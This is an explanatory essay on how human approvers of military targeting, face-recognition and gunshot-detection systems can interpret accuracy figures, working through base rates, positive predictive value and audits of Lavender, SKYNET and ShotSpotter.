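# Telling human approvers how often force-recommending systems are wrong

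## What an approver sees and what the figures mean

A force-recommending system is software that flags a person or object for a strike, stop, search or arrest and leaves the decision to a human. Armed forces use such systems to pick out vehicles, buildings and suspected fighters from surveillance data. Police use them to identify faces in photographs. The approver is the person, such as a commander, targeting officer or police officer, who must consent before anyone uses force based on the recommendation.

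Governments rely heavily on the human approver when they defend systems that recommend force. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote in a March 2026 post that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco 2026). But approval works as a check only if the approver can tell a sound recommendation from a mistaken one. To do that, the approver needs some knowledge of how often the system errs and some understanding of the number that often appears beside the recommendation on the screen.

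### A military targeting list

A 2020 exercise at Fort Liberty, a US Army base in North Carolina, is a simple example of the path from data to approval. According to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), an AI program scanned satellite images for possible targets, picked out a decommissioned tank and presented that choice to the soldiers in the command post, who confirmed it. The system then sent a message to a rocket launcher. When the program proposed the tank, it issued an alert, meaning one recommendation that a given person or object is a target or a match.

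Soldiers can judge a picture of a tank for themselves, but a list of people gives them much less to look at. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes Lavender, an Israeli military tool, as using machine learning to give residents of Gaza a numerical score for the suspected likelihood that they belong to an armed group. Officers reportedly set the score above which a person can become a target. The software apparently starts from surveillance data on people the military already suspects, finds characteristics they share, and searches for those characteristics in the rest of the population. A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, who headed the military's signals intelligence unit, describes a very similar machine and gives examples of what could raise a score, such as belonging to a chat group with a suspected militant or changing phones repeatedly. Human Rights Watch had no access to Lavender and worked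 from press reports, interviews, Sariel's book and an officer's public presentation.

Fortune (2024), citing testimony from unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reports that the scores range from 1 to 100. The officers said they spent only seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that it belonged to a man. Fortune could not verify their account.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject much of this. The IDF (2024) maintains that Lavender is a database that cross-references existing intelligence sources, and that a person's presence in it is not enough to make him a target. A trained analyst must identify the target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification, and an operational commander then decides whether to strike. The IDF describes the same safeguards for Habsora ("the Gospel"), which suggests buildings and other physical objects for analysts to research. On this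 account, there are at least two approvers, and neither need have used the tool directly. The IDF sets out their duties in some detail but gives no error rate for either tool, and it does not explain whether approvers receive any score with the name.

These accounts disagree about how much the software influences decisions and how much checking takes place. They agree that software can draw attention to a person or a building and that a human then decides, which is enough to raise the question of what that human should know.

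Users of the Pentagon's Maven Smart System see potential targets in satellite or drone video inside a yellow box, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the think tank CSIS. Vision of Humanity, a publication of the Institute for Economics and Peace, adds that models beneath the interface attach confidence scores to detections. A confidence score is a number that rates the system's certainty about a single alert. Vision of Humanity does not specify which users see these scores.

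### A police face search

Police begin with a photograph of someone they want to identify, known as the probe image. Before the search, they may alter it, for example by blurring pixels in a poor image or using a 3D model to recreate features the camera missed. The computer then checks the image against a list of known faces and suggests possible matches, according to *Police use of facial recognition*, a UK government guide. In the process that ASIS International's *New Research Identifies Weaknesses in Policies* describes, the software reduces the face to a template, compares it with those in the database and returns a list ordered by a score. An officer then judges whether the list holds a possible match, which further investigation is supposed to corroborate.

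The screen shows a row of photographs with the closest match first. Garvie (2023) writes in an article for American defence lawyers that the list can be empty or run to hundreds of faces, and that the officer who ran the search decides which photograph, if any, is a likely match.

The length of the list depends partly on the system's settings. The UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) names two, the number of top matches to return and the minimum score a face must reach to appear. Some systems apply the minimum. Others return the top 20, 50 or 100 faces whatever their scores, according to *How Forensic Face Recognition Works* (2019), a page by ROC, which sells the software. A system that always returns 20 faces will do so even when the database does not contain the person in the photograph, in which case all 20 people, including the top match, are innocent.

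ASIS International calls the number beside each face a confidence score, whereas NPL and ROC call it a similarity score, which is more exact. The number measures how alike two faces or records are, not the probability that they belong to the same person, so two strangers who look alike can score highly.

Garvie reports that most American agencies treat a match as an investigative lead, not as probable cause for an arrest. The US Department of Justice recommends the same, and advises officers who receive several candidates to review the top ones by hand before choosing one. Under this approach, an arrest is supposed to rest on evidence gathered after the search, but the officer who picks a face from the list still decides whom to investigate.

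### Four outcomes and the rates that come from them

Every system of this kind can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, a study of how people work with imperfect automated detectors, use the standard terms from signal detection theory. A hit is an alert on a real target, and a miss is a real target that gets no alert. A false alarm is an alert on something that is not a target, and a correct rejection is no alert when there is no target.

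Sorting cases into these four boxes requires the ground truth, the independently established fact of whether the person or object was what the system classified it as. In an invented example, we can stipulate the ground truth. Suppose a system examines 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are real targets. It flags 90% of the real targets and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else.

| | Real target | Not a target | Total |
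|---|---|---|---|
| **System issues an alert** | 900 hits | 4,950 false alarms | 5,850 |
| **System stays silent** | 100 misses | 94,050 correct rejections | 94,150 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The approver sees only the top row of the table. The 5,850 alerts arrive one at a time, with nothing to mark which are hits, and the other 94,150 people never appear on the screen. Outside an invented example, perhaps nobody will ever fill in the table. If Human Rights Watch is right about Lavender, even the examples the software learned from were people the military suspected of membership, rather than people whose membership someone had established.

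Five figures follow from the four counts.

| Figure | What it compares | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Real targets among everyone examined | 1,000 of 100,000, or 1% |
| Hit rate | Hits among all real targets | 900 of 1,000, or 90% |
| False-positive rate | False alarms among all non-targets | 4,950 of 99,000, or 5% |
| Positive predictive value | Hits among all alerts | 900 of 5,850, or about 15% |
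| Overall accuracy | Hits and correct rejections among everyone examined | 94,950 of 100,000, or about 95% |

The hit rate and the positive predictive value are easy to confuse because both have the 900 hits as the numerator. The hit rate divides them by the number of real targets, giving the share of targets that the system flags. The positive predictive value divides them by the number of alerts, giving the share of alerts that are correct, which is what someone looking at an alert wants to know. In the notation of Du and colleagues, the hit rate is Pr(Alert | Signal) and the positive predictive value is Pr(Signal | Alert). Engineers often call them recall and precision, respectively.

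Overall accuracy can make a system look much better than it is when targets are rare. In the example, the 94,050 correct rejections make up nearly all of the 95%, and no approver had to decide anything about those people. A system that never issued an alert would find no targets, but it would be right about 99,000 people out of 100,000 and score 99%.

The base rate depends on the deployed population, meaning the people or objects the system examines in use, not those its makers tested it on. With the same hit rate and false-positive rate, the system will produce a larger share of wrong alerts in a district where one person in a thousand is a target than in a district where one in ten is.

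The hit rate and the false-positive rate depend on the threshold, the score above which the system issues an alert. If officers lowered the threshold in the example, the system would catch some of the 100 targets it now misses, but it would also wrongly flag more than the current 4,950 people. Raising it would have the opposite effect. A hit rate means little without its threshold and false-positive rate, since a system that flagged everybody would have a hit rate of 100%.

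### What an approver might be told

A briefing officer might tell an approver looking at one of the 5,850 alerts that the system finds 90% of targets and wrongly flags only 5% of other people, or that it is 95% accurate. He might instead tell her that about 15 in every 100 of its alerts are right. Or she may get no briefing and read on the screen that this alert has a score of 87. All of these can be true of the same system at the same time, but they would give her very different ideas of how likely the flagged person is to be a target.

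The 90%, the 5% and the 95% describe how good the system is overall. They are useful to someone deciding whether to buy it, but they do not give the chance that an alert is right. To work out that chance from the hit rate and the false-positive rate, the approver needs the base rate, which she may not have, and must do arithmetic that people find hard. Du and colleagues call this a lack of directness. A figure is direct if a person can act on it without estimating something else or combining it with other information. The positive predictive value is direct because it gives the chance that an alert is right. Of 100 alerts like those she has been receiving, about 15 will be real targets.

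The positive predictive value is also the same for every alert. It is the chance that an alert is right when nothing else is known about it, and usually more is known. Some of the 5,850 people will have resembled known targets in many respects, while others will have only just crossed the threshold. The confidence score is meant to capture that difference. If it did so reliably, it would be the best of these figures for deciding on one person, because it would be about that person. The approver might then reasonably accept an alert scored 87 and refuse one scored 20, whatever the average for the whole list.

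Whether she can read the score in this way depends on calibration. A system is calibrated if about 80% of the alerts it scores at 80% are correct, and likewise at every other score. Scores are not guaranteed to be calibrated. According to Fortune, Lavender's score reflects how many characteristics a person matched, and putting such a count on a scale of 1 to 100 does not make it a probability. Even calibrated scores may not help an approver tell one alert from another, since a system that gave every alert in the example a score of 15% would be very nearly calibrated. If the scores are calibrated, their average over all the alerts must equal the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, which is about 15% in the example. If every alert on the screen had a score above 80, the scores could not be calibrated, but an approver could work this out without testing only if she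 knew the 15% figure.

In both settings, the approver may well have only the score, or just the name, box or photograph it belongs to. She can still refuse if she has her own evidence, such as a report that places the person elsewhere or a photograph that plainly shows someone different. Without such evidence she has only a score of 87, and an alert with that score could be very probably right or very probably wrong. Refusing everything would throw out the 900 real targets along with the 4,950 mistakes. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, would lead her to accept everything anyway. Can a person who has only the confidence score refuse on good grounds, and if not, what else does she need to know?

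## Working out how often an alert is right

An approver who has only a confidence score lacks the positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that are correct. An organisation can calculate this figure from the hit rate, the false-positive rate and the base rate before anyone has acted on an alert. Once the system is in use, the organisation can instead estimate it by checking a random sample of real alerts, provided someone can find out the truth about the people or objects in the sample.

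### Calculating it from the error rates

The calculation uses Bayes' rule, which turns the chance that a target sets off an alert into the chance that an alert concerns a target.

Let *b* stand for the base rate, *h* for the hit rate and *f* for the false-positive rate. Someone picked at random from the people examined is a target with probability *b*, and the system flags a target with probability *h*, so the chance of picking a flagged target is *h* × *b*. The same person is not a target with probability 1 − *b*, and the system flags a non-target with probability *f*, so the chance of picking a wrongly flagged person is *f* × (1 − *b*). Every alert belongs to one of these two groups. The share that is correct is therefore

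**Positive predictive value = (*h* × *b*) / (*h* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))**

In the invented example, *h* is 0.9, *f* is 0.05 and *b* is 0.01. The top of the fraction is 0.009 and the bottom is 0.009 + 0.0495 = 0.0585, so the share of alerts that are correct is about 0.15. This matches the 900 correct alerts out of 5,850 for 100,000 people.

The next table keeps the software and the 100,000 people examined but changes how many of them are targets.

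| Base rate | Hits | False alarms | Share of alerts that are correct | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | about 2% | about 95% |
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | about 15% | about 95% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 4,500 | about 67% | 94.5% |
| 50% | 45,000 | 2,500 | about 95% | 92.5% |

An alert from this system can be almost worthless or very strong evidence, depending on where the army or police force uses it. Overall accuracy doesn't show this, and even falls slightly as the alerts become more trustworthy. The top row might describe a system that searches a whole population, and the bottom row one that examines only people whom investigators already have good reason to suspect.

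Bayes' rule is easier to use with odds. The system is 18 times as likely to flag a target as a non-target (90% against 5%), so an alert multiplies the odds that someone is a target by 18. At a base rate of 1%, those odds rise from 1 to 99 to 18 to 99, or 2 to 11, which is the same 15%. If the approver also has a witness report of a kind that is ten times as likely to exist for a target as for anyone else, the odds become 20 to 11, or about 65%. This holds only if the report is independent of the alert. If the witness became suspicious because of the same phone records that the software used, the approver would be counting one piece of evidence twice.

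When targets are rare, the share of alerts that are correct depends far more on the false-positive rate than on the hit rate, so a supplier's false-positive rate is more important than any high hit rate it advertises. If the example system caught every target, the share of correct alerts would rise only from 15% to 17%. Cutting its false-positive rate from 5% to 0.5% instead would raise the share to 65%.

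People who see these figures without the base rate tend to mistake one for another. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mammogram that detects 80% of breast cancers and wrongly flags 10% of healthy women. If 1% of the women have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive have it. Physicians sometimes give that figure as 80%, an error that *Two base rates, two weights* (Shavit, 2026) calls the inverse fallacy.

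The calculation is only as accurate as its three inputs. The hit rate and the false-positive rate must come from a test at the same threshold and on people like those the system is used on. The base rate is usually the hardest to get, because an army that knew how many members of an armed group lived in a district would probably know a good deal about who they were.

There is a partial way round this. The organisation can always count its alerts, and if it trusts the two error rates it can work backwards from the share of people flagged, *a*, to the base rate:

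***b* = (*a* − *f*) / (*h* − *f*)**

The example system flags 5.85% of people, so the estimated base rate is (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.9 − 0.05) = 0.01, which matches the true rate of 1%. But the method is unreliable when targets are rare, because nearly all the alerts are false and a small error in the assumed false-positive rate can greatly change the estimated number of real targets. If the false-positive rate were actually 5.5%, the same number of alerts would imply a base rate of about 0.4%, and only about 6% of the alerts would be correct instead of 15%. An organisation that does not know its base rate should show approvers the results for several plausible values.

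### SKYNET and 55 million phones

Leaked slides in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) contain enough figures to attempt the calculation for a real system. In June 2012, analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA) presented an experiment to find al-Qaeda couriers from mobile phone records. Their software compared phones on 80 features, including how they travelled, and scored about 55 million phone identifiers that the agency had seen in Pakistan. One person can use several phones or SIM cards, so this is not a count of people.

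The analysts had only seven known courier phones to test the software with. They withheld one at a time, trained the software on the rest, and checked whether it could pick out the withheld phone from 100,000 others chosen at random, which they assumed did not belong to couriers. At a threshold that missed half the couriers, the software wrongly flagged 0.18% of the random phones. The analysts then added training examples from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", and the false-positive rate fell to 0.008%.

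Even at these low rates, screening 55 million phones would produce thousands of false alarms: 99,000 at 0.18%, as Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* also calculated, and 4,400 at 0.008%. Calculating the positive predictive value also requires the number of courier phones among the 55 million. The NSA slides do not include that number, and the agency may not have known it. The table uses three invented numbers.

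| Courier phones among the 55 million | Hits, if the software misses half | Share of alerts correct at 0.18% | Share of alerts correct at 0.008% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.05% | about 1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5% | about 10% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | about 5% | about 53% |

Even with the lower false-positive rate, an alert would be as likely to be right as wrong only if there were about 8,800 courier phones in Pakistan. It seems very unlikely that the couriers of al-Qaeda's senior leaders had that many phones, so most of the alerts at this threshold would have been false.

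However, analysts did not have to use this threshold. They could start at the top of the software's ranked list of phones and stop after a few hundred. Among the 500 phones that the better version scored highest, 21 were already "tasked", meaning that the agency had selected them for surveillance. A random choice of 500 would have turned up fewer than one. The software was clearly better than chance at finding tasked phones, but this is little help in estimating how many of the 500 belonged to couriers. The other 479 might have belonged to couriers nobody had noticed or to people who merely travelled like couriers, and the 21 were only phones that the agency thought worth watching.

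Even counting errors can be hard. The analysts attributed one high-scoring phone to Ahmad Zaidan, a journalist who worked for Al Jazeera, and recorded him as a member of al-Qaeda. Zaidan, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden, denies any association with the group. His phone was a success if the aim was to find phones that moved and communicated like a courier's, but if the aim was to find people who carried messages for al-Qaeda, it was, on his account, a false alarm.

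Press coverage in 2016, such as Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?*, raised the possibility that the program had mislabelled thousands of Pakistanis, and some reports connected its output to killings in drone strikes. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* presents both the criticisms of the data scientist Patrick Ball and the objections of Martin Robbins, who disputed the reporting in The Guardian.

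The public record better supports the sceptics. The analysts described their results as preliminary, and none of the slides mentions a strike. A courier is also more useful to an intelligence agency alive, because he may lead it to the people whose messages he carries. Zaidan later sued the US government, claiming that SKYNET had put him on a list of people to be killed. In 2018 a federal judge dismissed his claim, partly because he had not alleged that the United States had targeted anyone on the SKYNET list. A later version of the method could still have contributed to a decision to strike. As Popular Science points out, outsiders do not know whether the agency refined the method or abandoned it.

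The harm from a given share of wrong alerts depends on how the alerts are used. Sending 4,400 innocent people's phones to analysts for a second look wastes work and invades privacy, but using the same list as grounds for a strike would be indefensible.

### Checking a sample of real alerts

An organisation that already has alerts can avoid most of these unknowns. It can draw a random sample of alerts, check whether each was correct, and divide the number of correct alerts by the number drawn. It doesn't need to know the base rate, the hit rate or the false-positive rate, because the mix of correct and incorrect alerts already reflects all three.

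Auditors have to choose the alerts they check at random. If they look only at alerts that led to strikes or arrests, the software will seem more accurate than it is, because approvers will already have removed some of the weakest alerts. Looking only at alerts that drew complaints will make it seem less accurate than it is.

Chance also affects the result, and the usual way to express this is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would include the true value in about 95% of many repeated samples. For reasonably large samples, the interval extends about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) either side of the measured share *p*, where *n* is the number of alerts checked. The following figures use the Wilson interval, a slight refinement that works better for small samples. In each case, the auditors found that 15% of the alerts they checked were correct.

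| Alerts checked | Correct | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 5% to 36% |
| 100 | 15 | 9% to 23% |
| 1,000 | 150 | 13% to 17% |

Auditors need to check about four times as many alerts to halve the width of the interval. The total number of alerts hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it, so a sample of 1,000 gives nearly as precise an estimate for five million alerts as for 50,000. If auditors check 100 alerts and find no errors, the true share of errors could still be about 3%.

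The same reasoning applies to the tests behind a calculation. The NSA's false-positive rate of 0.008% is eight phones out of 100,000. With a count that small, the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 0.003% to 0.016%, or about 1,900 to 8,700 false alarms across the 55 million. That range excludes the larger uncertainty about the threshold, which depended on the scores of seven phones.

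A bigger sample will not help if the people checking it are biased. A checker who first sees that the system flagged someone, perhaps with a high score, is likely to read ambiguous evidence as confirmation. Suppose that 15 of 100 alerts are correct, and the checker recognises all 15 but also accepts 17 of the 85 wrong ones. He will report that 32 were correct, more than double the true number. To prevent this, auditors can mix flagged cases with unflagged ones, hide which are which, and have each checker record a judgement before seeing the system's. Von Felten and colleagues had participants record their judgements first in an experiment on diagnostic software. Participants named a disease, saw the software's advice, and could then change their answer. The first answer let the researchers distinguish participants who followed the advice from those who already agreed with it.

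An audit also depends on what the checkers compare the alert with. For a suspected tank, someone may be able to visit the site or get a better picture. But when the alert says a man belongs to an armed group, the checkers often have only another intelligence judgement, perhaps based on the same intercepted calls that raised his score. The audit then measures how often the software agrees with the analysts, including when both are wrong. The training examples the NSA added to SKYNET had this weakness, since a phone number in a report about couriers need not belong to a courier. The check that Israeli officers reportedly ran on a sample of Lavender's names may have had it too.

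A sample of alerts also leaves out the targets the system did not flag, so auditors can use it to estimate that 15% of alerts are correct, but not whether the system finds nine targets in ten or one in ten. To estimate that hit rate, they would have to check people the system did not flag. In the invented example, only 100 of those 94,150 people are targets, so a random sample of 1,000 would include about one target. The hit rate matters less to someone deciding on a single alert than to a commander who takes the absence of alerts as a sign that an area is safe.

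Finally, the measured share of correct alerts goes out of date. If officers in the example raised the threshold so that the system caught 70% of targets and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, the share would rise from 15% to 41%. If they kept the old threshold but moved the system to a district with a tenth as many targets, the share would drop to 2%. Calibrated scores can become inaccurate for the same reason. The NSA analysts had a similar problem when an early detector did much worse against phones that had stayed in Pakistan and Afghanistan than it had in their initial tests. The organisation should therefore record the date, place and threshold with each audit result, and repeat the audit when any of these changes.

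Auditors will still be unable to judge some alerts. Suppose they check 100 and find that 15 were correct and 45 were wrong, but cannot decide about the other 40. From the same results, they could report 15% correct if they count the unresolved alerts as wrong, 55% if they count them as correct, or 25% if they leave them out.

### ShotSpotter and what counts as a correct alert

The dispute over ShotSpotter, a gunshot alarm that many American cities have used, is largely about such unresolved alerts. Sensors pick up loud bangs, and software estimates where they came from and discards those that are clearly not gunfire. An employee of the vendor, SoundThinking, then listens to the recording and decides whether to alert the police. ShotSpotter flags a place instead of a person, but Chicago police gave its alerts the same priority as a gun crime in progress, and some of the officers they sent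 stopped people nearby.

SoundThinking claims that ShotSpotter is 97% accurate. It commissioned the consulting firm Edgeworth Economics to check this, and the firm's *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023) confirmed a rate of 97.63% for 2022 and 97.69% for the three years before. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department’s Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) found that about 9% of alerts led to evidence of a gun-related crime. Neither figure is the positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that followed real gunfire.

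For the 97% figure, Edgeworth Economics counted as errors alerts without gunfire, gunfire that the system missed or dismissed, and gunfire that it placed more than 25 metres from the true location. The firm gives a separate figure of 0.36% for alerts where clients later indicated that no gunfire had occurred. If that were the true share of false alerts, about 99.6% of alerts would be correct.

But these figures count an error only if a police department reports it to the company. An officer who finds nothing at the scene usually cannot tell whether he missed a gunman or the noise was a firework, so he has no definite error to report. Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022) make this objection and add that the company had not reported false-positive and false-negative rates under realistic conditions.

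Edgeworth Economics tried to test whether weak reporting had distorted the result. In one test, it removed the departments that reported the fewest potential errors. In another, it assumed that those departments had reported as many as a department at the 10th percentile, and that all the extra reports were false alerts. The accuracy rate fell by less than one percentage point each time, so the departments that reported least were not raising the average much. The tests don't show that the other departments reported most of their errors, because a department at the 10th percentile may report very few of the false alerts it receives.

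Chicago's 9% has the opposite problem. The Inspector General's staff examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Officers were supposed to report an outcome after each response, and 41,830 alerts had one on record. The outcome was a crime probably involving a gun in 4,556 cases, which is 9.1% of all alerts or 10.9% of those with a recorded outcome. The digital rights group EFF (2021) gave the 9% as a share of the smaller total, an easy mistake given the wording of the Inspector General's own summary.

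Officers gave most of the remaining alerts a code for miscellaneous police service, which they used 29,480 times. The code meant that they had completed no case report, so it could cover both a firework and a shooting whose perpetrator had driven away. University of Michigan (2026), a policy brief, makes the mistake of treating all such alerts as wrong when it cites a similar Chicago finding by the MacArthur Justice Center, a legal advocacy group, as evidence of "false positive" reports. EFF reported that the Deputy Inspector General, Deborah Witzburg, had said of the Chicago findings, "It's not about technological accuracy".

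The share of correct alerts could also be below 9%. The Inspector General's staff included charges for illegal gun possession, so an alert set off by a firework could count among the 4,556 if the officers who responded found someone carrying an unlicensed pistol. They also counted each alert separately, even where the dispatch database marked it as a duplicate, so one shooting could add several alerts to the total.

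The company, SoundThinking, argues in its response, *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood*, that officers can fail to find evidence of real gunfire for many reasons. They may arrive late or have little time to search, the shooter may pick up the shell casings, and witnesses may leave or refuse to talk. The company defines a false positive as an alert sent when there was no gunfire, and puts the rate at 0.5% across all customers. It adds that police would soon stop relying on a system that kept sending them on pointless calls, and that its alerts in the period led Chicago police to more than 800 gunshot victims whom nobody had reported to 911.

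The company is right that a lack of physical evidence doesn't make an alert false, but its own position has a similar gap because a lack of complaints doesn't show that an alert was correct. It also describes the alert as digital evidence that gunfire occurred. The recording may well be useful evidence, and an expert who did not know the company's conclusion could listen to it. But SoundThinking's classification of a sound as gunfire cannot be the ground truth for checking that classification. The 800 victims, if the count is right, show that some alerts were very valuable, but the count does not show how many of the others were wrong.

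New York's records are more helpful because police there separated alerts they had shown to be false from alerts they could not resolve. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*, officers responded to 940 alerts in June 2023. They confirmed 122 as shootings (13%), classified 47 as unfounded (5%), for example because of firecrackers, and could not confirm the other 771 (82%). If officers were right about the alerts they resolved, the positive predictive value for that month was between 13% (if none of the unconfirmed alerts followed gunfire) and 95% (if all of them did).

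That range is too wide to guide anyone, but it is evidence against the company's 0.5%. In one month, New York officers confirmed that ten times that share of alerts were false, and some of the 771 were presumably false too. One month in New York may not be typical of every city, but we would expect this result if police often decide that an alert was false without reporting it to the vendor.

A city could make the range much narrower by properly investigating a random sample of the unconfirmed alerts, with a second search in daylight, camera footage, interviews with neighbours and a blind review of the audio. If 60 in 100 turned out to be gunfire, New York's figure for June would be about 62%. Cities often do not collect even the basic information. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Wilson Center Releases Independent Evaluation of Fayetteville’s ShotSpotter Installation* acknowledges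 that a later evaluation in Fayetteville, North Carolina, had no data on whether officers verified the gunshots at the scene.

New York's contract gave the vendor no reason to improve this figure. It required a score of at least 90%, which the city calculated by dividing alerts by the sum of alerts, missed shootings and shootings wrongly dismissed. False alerts count in both the top and bottom of that fraction, so adding more of them raises the score. In February 2022 the Manhattan sensors produced 105 alerts, and the system missed or wrongly dismissed 30 shootings, for a failing score of 78%. Another 200 alerts for fireworks would have raised the score to 91%, which is a pass.

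The New York police objected that the Comptroller's count included only what officers established at the scene, and that some alerts might later prove real, although the department did not track this. In a letter to the Comptroller, SoundThinking (2024) argued that the audit "measures the wrong thing", because what matters is whether the system makes police aware of gunfire, helps them respond quickly and safely, and saves lives. Those are fair grounds for a city to keep paying for the system, since a city might reasonably send a patrol car to ten false alarms to reach one person who has been shot.

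An officer deciding whether to stop someone near the scene needs to know how likely that person is to have fired a gun. Even if every alert followed real gunfire, a particular passer-by might not be the shooter. In Chicago, the Inspector General's staff could link 1,056 alerts to stops of 1,740 people. Officers recovered at least one gun after 152 of those alerts, or about 14%. This is not a positive predictive value either, because someone carrying a gun may not have fired it, and a shooter may have thrown his away. But it is more relevant to the officer's decision than the 97%, because it reflects what police found when they stopped people.

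## Accuracy claims for Israeli and American targeting systems

Outsiders can rarely check a military targeting system the way a city can check a gunshot alert, by sending someone to look for shell casings. The few public accuracy figures came from anonymous officers or from press reports about tests. To judge such a figure, we need to know what the checkers counted as correct, which people or objects they examined, what the threshold was, who did the checking and whether the approvers heard the result.

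### Lavender's 90%

The best-known accuracy figure is for Lavender, the Israeli tool that reportedly gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. It comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), a joint investigation with its sister publication, Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. These sources said that about two weeks after the war began in October 2023, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people the software had selected and found that about 90% of the selections were correct. They said the army then gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists.

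Until then, Lavender had been an auxiliary tool. Afterwards, according to the officers, nobody had to ask why the software had chosen a man or look at the intelligence behind the choice. Four of the six said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, most of them supposedly junior members of Hamas. For these junior targets, the only remaining check was a brief one that the target was male, since the army believed that the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad have no women. A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. At that pace, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or just over five working weeks.

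The Israeli military rejects this account. In a statement to The Guardian, the IDF denies using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It calls the tool a database, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the military may attack, and says analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and the IDF's own further restrictions. It says commanders assess the military advantage and expected civilian harm for each target, using the information they have before the strike, and that it does not attack when the expected harm is excessive. It also "outright rejects" the claim that it had any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. The statement does not mention the sample or the 90%. A spokesperson separately denied to +972 Magazine that a kill list existed.

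A few days after the investigation appeared, IDF spokesman Nadav Shoshani defended using Lavender to collect and analyse information before operations (UPI, 2024). *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

Some of the evidence is on the record. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the colonel in charge of the military's Data Science and AI centre described a machine that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people make the final decisions. This seems to contradict the IDF's denial that it uses any system to predict whether someone is a terrorist. But the accuracy check, the 37,000 names and the 20 seconds all come from officers whom the magazine does not name.

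Those officers disagree about timing. Some date the sweeping approval to about two weeks into the war, while one, called E., claimed that the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two. If E. is right, much of the bombing came before the sample and could not have depended on it. Unlike some of the others, B. trusted the software and thought it had proved itself, which makes his admission of a 10% error rate more believable. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the IDF gives access to its systems.

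### What 90% would mean

If the check took place as the officers describe, it was better than most suppliers' tests in one respect. The staff drew names at random from the system's alerts, so the 90% figure is a positive predictive value.

The 90% figure also implies a very low false-positive rate. About 3,700 of the 37,000 names would be wrong. If the software rated nearly all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, those 3,700 would be only about 0.16% of the people who were not militants. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise that its product cleared more than 99.8% of innocent people, even though one in ten names on the list was wrong.

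The magazine does not give the exact size of the sample. If the staff checked 300 names and found 270 correct, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy is about 86% to 93%, or between 2,600 and 5,100 wrong names in 37,000. With a sample of 500, the range would be about 2,800 to 4,800 wrong names, so the exact sample size makes little difference. These figures count people whom the software marked wrongly, and the number of them whom the army then attacked is not public.

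The interval accounts only for sampling error. It applies to the list of 37,000 only if the list had the same threshold and the same definition of a militant as the sample, and the officers' testimony suggests that neither stayed fixed. B. said that on days when they ran out of targets with high enough ratings, they attacked at a lower threshold. He also said that the number changed all the time, depending on how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative, and that 37,000 was a peak. When the definition was broad, the software began to bring up police officers and civil defence workers.

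The definition of a militant also affects what the 90% measured. +972 Magazine once describes it as accuracy in identifying affiliation with Hamas, but elsewhere implies that it was the share of people flagged who belonged to the military wing. Hamas also governed Gaza, so flagging a policeman might count as correct under the first description and as a mistake under the second. The IDF's statement sets a narrower test than affiliation. It says lawful targets are members of an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, and people who directly participate in hostilities. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the staff who checked the sample used the same loose definition, they would have counted some of the software's worst mistakes as correct.

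The next table shows how much these assumptions matter. The first row uses the reported figure as given, and the other two use invented numbers.

| Assumption | Share of names correct | Wrong names in 37,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The sample and the list had the same threshold and definition | 90% | 3,700 |
| One in ten of the people counted as correct was a civilian employee of the Hamas government | 81% | about 7,000 |
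| The sample came from the 10,000 highest ratings, and only 60% of the other 27,000 names were correct | about 68% | 11,800 |

Staff could also have made the software look less accurate than it was by counting every doubtful name as wrong. But the officers describe pressure to produce more targets, which would tend to lower the threshold and broaden the definition, and both changes make a list less reliable.

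Even when the name is correct, a strike may hit the wrong person. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes happened because a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger, whom the army then bombed at home with his family. If the staff checked only whether the name belonged to a member of Hamas, they would have counted such an alert as correct. The magazine also reports that the intended target was sometimes not in the house when the bomb fell. Suppose that 90% of the names were right, 90% of those men still had their phones, and 90% of those were at home. Then about 73% of the strikes would have reached a militant.

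The remaining check on a target's sex could do little to reduce these errors. If three of the ten wrong names in every hundred belonged to women, removing them would raise the share of correct names from 90% to about 93%. The officers said they had no procedure for catching a man whom the software had marked by mistake.

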